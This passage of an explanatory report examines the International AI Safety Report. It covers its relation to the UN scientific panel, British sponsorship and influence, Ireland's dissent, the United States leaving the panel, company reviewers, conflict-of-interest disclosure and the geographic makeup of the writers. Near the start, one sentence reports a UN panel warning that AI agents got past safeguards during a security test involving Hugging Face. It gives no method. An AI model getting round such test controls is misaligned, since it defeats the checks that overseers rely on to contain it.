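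But the UN panel also works on frontier risks. Its first thematic brief was about loss of control, one of the main subjects of the 2026 report. In September the panel warned that AI agents had got past safeguards during a security test involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026). That warning was a quick publication on a new development, much like a Key Update, and the division of labour Bengio described now looks less clear.

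At least one other person, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has served on both bodies. He has been India's nominee on the report's advisory panel since the interim edition, and Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* lists him as a member of the UN panel. No one is known to work for both secretariats.

### The next edition

As of 5 December 2026, there is no known announcement of a third edition, or of a Chair or lead writers for one, and no known Key Update since the 2026 report. The Australian government's page on the updates, revised in June 2026, still describes the November 2025 update as the second of two.

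At the same point a year earlier, both updates were out, Clare and Prunkl were publicly in charge, and the full report was two months from publication. If Bengio's team is working to the same schedule, it is doing so with much less publicity. The next edition may come later in 2027, or the UN panel may be taking up time that Bengio would otherwise have spent on the report.

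## How independent and how representative is the team?

No government or company can veto what the writers say, but the project depends heavily on Britain, and the contributors have disclosed little about their interests beyond their employers. At least two-thirds of the writers of both full reports worked at American or British organisations.

### Britain's role

The UK government (2025) acknowledges that Britain commissioned the report and houses most of the secretariat. The Crown owns all three main editions, and the first two are numbered in the research series of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that AISI belongs to. Ministers from Britain and from the country hosting the next summit wrote forewords to all three. The report is easy to mistake for an official British document, and Ali called it a "U.K. government report" in Princeton's article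 about the university's contributors.

Crown ownership doesn't let Britain keep a published edition out of circulation, because the reports come with an Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt them.

Some people involved in the reports also work for the British state. The UK's panel member in January 2025, Chris Johnson, was DSIT's chief scientific adviser. The interim report thanks AISI, which also hosted the secretariat, for feedback. Nicole Wheeler was at the University of Birmingham for the first full report, but the 2026 edition lists her at the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a research funder that DSIT sponsors. Since at least one writer worked for a government body, the reports evidently call the writers independent in the sense that nobody instructs them.

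Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reports that in April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competitive bidding. The government's first justification was Mila's special tie to Bengio, the report's Chair. The contract may have paid for the growth of the Montreal secretariat that year. Kahl adds that Bengio sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds AI safety research, and leads a project it funds at LawZero, his non-profit. Kahl objects that, while each role may be properly governed on its own, nobody has been shown to check how the roles interact.

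The Chair's control of the text is the main safeguard against British pressure. Bengio wrote in the forewords to the first two reports that it was important to him that the government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". He also has some bargaining power, because a public resignation by such a prominent scientist would embarrass the government that chose him.

Governments have much less control over this report than over the climate assessments that inspired it. Representatives of 195 states approve the summary of each climate report line by line. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that critics have accused the climate panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Bengio doesn't have to compromise in this way, but the drawback is that no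 government has committed itself to his conclusions.

Pouget and colleagues also object that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" that gave the Chair full editorial control. The British account is that the Chair and the panel agreed to the rules. Both could be true if the UK wrote the rules and the others accepted them.

There is no known case of Britain changing a finding. But the secretariat doesn't publish the comments it collects or the edits it coordinates, so an outsider would have trouble spotting one. Britain probably had the most influence at the start, when it picked the Chair and set the terms of the job.

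### Ireland's dissent

The interim report prints the objections of only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's research funder at the time. He has two entries in the section on differing views.

In his first entry, Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative". The report did say that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought its language could leave the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He worried that this would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In his second, he asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democracy and the spread of information, and on the regulations that could reduce the risks. He also called the lack of attention to human-rights assessments "a significant omission".

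The objection about human rights seems to have had some effect. Seoighe told Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025) that "the team in the UK" had addressed it in later versions. His wording suggests that panel members dealt mostly with the British secretariat, even though the final decision belonged to a Chair in Montreal. Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, also joined the project for the first full report. Seoighe said she became part of the core writing group, but the report lists her as a senior adviser.

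By then Seoighe was defending the focus on risk. The point, he told Silicon Republic, was to ask "what can go wrong?"

Neither full report has a section on differing views, so any later dissent would have to be in a footnote, which the rules also allow. The panel may have been happier with these editions, which had more time and more reviewers. Or members may have seen little to gain from adding a few lines of dissent at the back of a long document.

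Ireland's success over human rights may not have lasted. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues list human rights among the broader concerns that other assessments consider, and say their report aims to complement those assessments.

### The United States leaves the panel

Saif M. Khan of the US Commerce Department sat on the panel for both the interim report and the first full report. The *International AI Safety Report* panel list of 4 July 2025 still includes an American, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. In November, the UK government's second Key Update still gave the number of countries on the panel as 30. The 2026 report lists 29, with only the United States missing.

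When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the US had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. No official reason is known, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. The administration may have disliked the text, and it may also have been avoiding international agreements in general, since the US left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026. Its AI policy had already changed by then. Ali noted that Vice President J.D. Vance signalled a shift at the Paris summit in February 2025, a few weeks after the first full report.

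The report lost little in practice because panel members only give feedback. A third of the writers still came from American universities and think tanks, and the leading American AI companies reviewed the draft.

The episode is also the best evidence so far that the team can publish without a powerful government's support. The evidence would be stronger if people outside the project knew what the Americans had asked for and whether the writers had refused. The political loss is more serious, because most of the leading developers are based in the US.

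### Companies as reviewers

For the interim report, Bengio and his team "intentionally excluded" private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest. But governments could nominate anyone to the advisory panel, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony.

The interim report also uses an asterisk in its reference list to mark every work that an AI company published, as well as preprints with at least half their authors at AI companies. Readers can therefore see how much of the evidence comes from the industry under review.

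Bengio changed his approach for the full report by inviting companies and civil society groups to submit evidence. He explained that companies had driven most of the recent progress in AI and also researched its risks. DSIT said the feedback would help the report keep pace with the technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*.

AI Forum New Zealand, which took part, says it was one of 80 organisations invited to contribute. It set up a sub-committee to respond because the process was confidential. The January 2025 edition credits 33 civil society groups and companies, so if the figure of 80 is right, more than half of those invited either didn't respond or weren't credited.

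The companies that reviewed the 2026 draft include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and smaller firms such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda and Qhala in Kenya. No Chinese developer is listed, although Zhipu reviewed the previous edition. The gap is notable because the report has a section on open-weight models, a field in which Chinese companies are among the leaders.

Companies know things about their models that they haven't published, so their comments can correct mistakes that nobody else would notice. Companies can also use the review to argue privately for gentler wording about their own products. The writers choose which comments to accept, and none of them was listed as working for a major AI developer. But readers can't compare what Meta or OpenAI asked for with the final text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes that comparison possible for its climate assessments by publishing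 reviewers' comments along with the authors' responses.

### What the contributors have disclosed

The UK government rules call for reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". In practice, the reports name each person's employer and note some job changes. The interim report says that Paul Christiano and Pascale Fung advised the writers before joining the US AI Safety Institute and Meta. The first full report has a similar note about Olubayo Adekanmbi, who moved to the company EqualyzAI. Presumably someone decided that the new jobs were incompatible with advising, but no written policy on this is known.

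An employer's name doesn't reveal shares, consulting work or grants. Before the Bletchley summit, when the report didn't yet exist, the campaign group The Citizens wrote in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that it was unclear whether Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, still had a financial interest in the company. It also pointed out that he had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. The note beside Christiano's name in the interim report doesn't answer this kind of question, but a declaration of interests would.

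No published declarations of interests by the writers or senior advisers are known. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, describe what other scientific bodies do:

| Body | How it handles experts' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Searchable public database of individual declarations |
| World Health Organization | Disclosure ahead of meetings and reports |
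| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews |

Tucker and colleagues were criticizing the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs, which had published no individual declarations either. They stressed that the lack of published declarations was not evidence of capture, and the same is true of Bengio's report. His secretariat may well collect confidential forms, as the climate panel does. Even so, it would help readers to know that the forms exist and who checks them.

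Experts also have a stake in their own research. Shayne Longpre, one of the writers, co-wrote the first work listed in the interim report's references. Bengio's note about o3 in the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes scores from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics. Two Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, were on the writing team, but there is no evidence that either influenced the choice of test. Overlaps like these are hard to avoid in a small field, because the people best qualified to summarise the research often did it themselves.

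### Where the writers work

The table groups people by where their organisation is based, which may differ from where they live or come from. The writers include the team's leaders. The last column counts the countries and international bodies that nominated panel members.

| Location | Writers, January 2025 | Writers, 2026 | Senior advisers, 2026 | Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
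| United Kingdom | 5 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 4 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of the world | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| International, independent or unclear | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **33** | **24** | **32** |

The American share of the writers fell and the British share doubled, so the two countries together still supplied about two-thirds. Neither writing team had anyone listed at an organisation in Africa, Latin America, India or Japan. Bengio and colleagues report that probably fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, yet only one writer in 2026, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in China, was listed at an organisation in any of those regions.

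The panel is far more international, but it can only comment. The senior advisers are in between, with one from Brazil and one from Chile. They came from a wider range of countries in January 2025, when they also included Adekanmbi, who had been at Data Science Nigeria, and Alice Oh of the South Korean university KAIST. Neither was an adviser in 2026.

Much of the research the writers have to summarise comes from the US and Britain, so some concentration there is to be expected. But that can't fully explain why nobody on the team is from Japan, India or South Korea, which all have strong computer science departments.

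The three groups also come from different kinds of organisation. Universities employed 17 of the 30 writers in January 2025 but 14 of the 33 in 2026, while the number from think tanks, non-profits and similar organisations rose from nine to 12. A larger share of the senior advisers, 17 of the 24, are at universities. More than half of the members named on the July 2025 panel list worked for governments, public agencies or international bodies.

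Pouget and colleagues made the main published criticism of the project's breadth in August 2024. They wrote that it involved only a few dozen countries, "largely high-income", and had no way for the public to submit views. They did praise the writers for representing a variety of institutions, regions and specialisms. Some of the critics were insiders, or soon would be. Ng had written for the interim report, Claire Dennis was on the secretariat by January 2025, and Scott Singer joined the writers for the 2026 edition. (The paper warns that its authors didn't all agree with every point.)

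The same paper offers the best defence of the project. It calls such limits "inevitable compromises" and argues that including more parties makes an assessment slower and less focused. That is a good reason to keep the number of governments small, but a weaker one for having so few writers from outside North America and Europe, because replacing one writer with another doesn't make the team larger.

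### Which views of AI risk the team represents

There is no known survey of the writers' opinions, but their employers give a rough indication of them. In January 2025, six of the 30 writers worked at organisations that mainly study advanced AI or extreme risks: Epoch AI, KIRA, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Concordia AI. By 2026, at least nine of 33 did, with new writers from Forethought, SaferAI, Apollo Research and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. This increase and the departure of specialists in bias, copyright and energy use both fit the report's narrower focus on emerging risks. Bengio may have chosen writers to match that focus.

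People's employers don't always indicate what they think, and the team includes sceptics. Arvind Narayanan has advised on all three main editions, and Sayash Kapoor has written for both full reports. Marietje Schaake, another adviser on all three, told Computer Weekly in 2024 that leaders should deal with "present day harms such as bias" while preparing for more powerful AI.

Bengio, not the sceptics, has the final say. He is one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The rule that reports must explain where experts disagree limits how far his opinions can shape the text, but it doesn't limit his choice of subjects.

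Tucker and colleagues raised a similar concern about the UN panel, whose emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. They didn't doubt those members' integrity, but argued that unless the panel explains how it ranked its topics, readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or who its members are. There is also no known public record of whom Bengio consulted before narrowing the 2026 report, or of how many of them wanted to keep the subjects he dropped.
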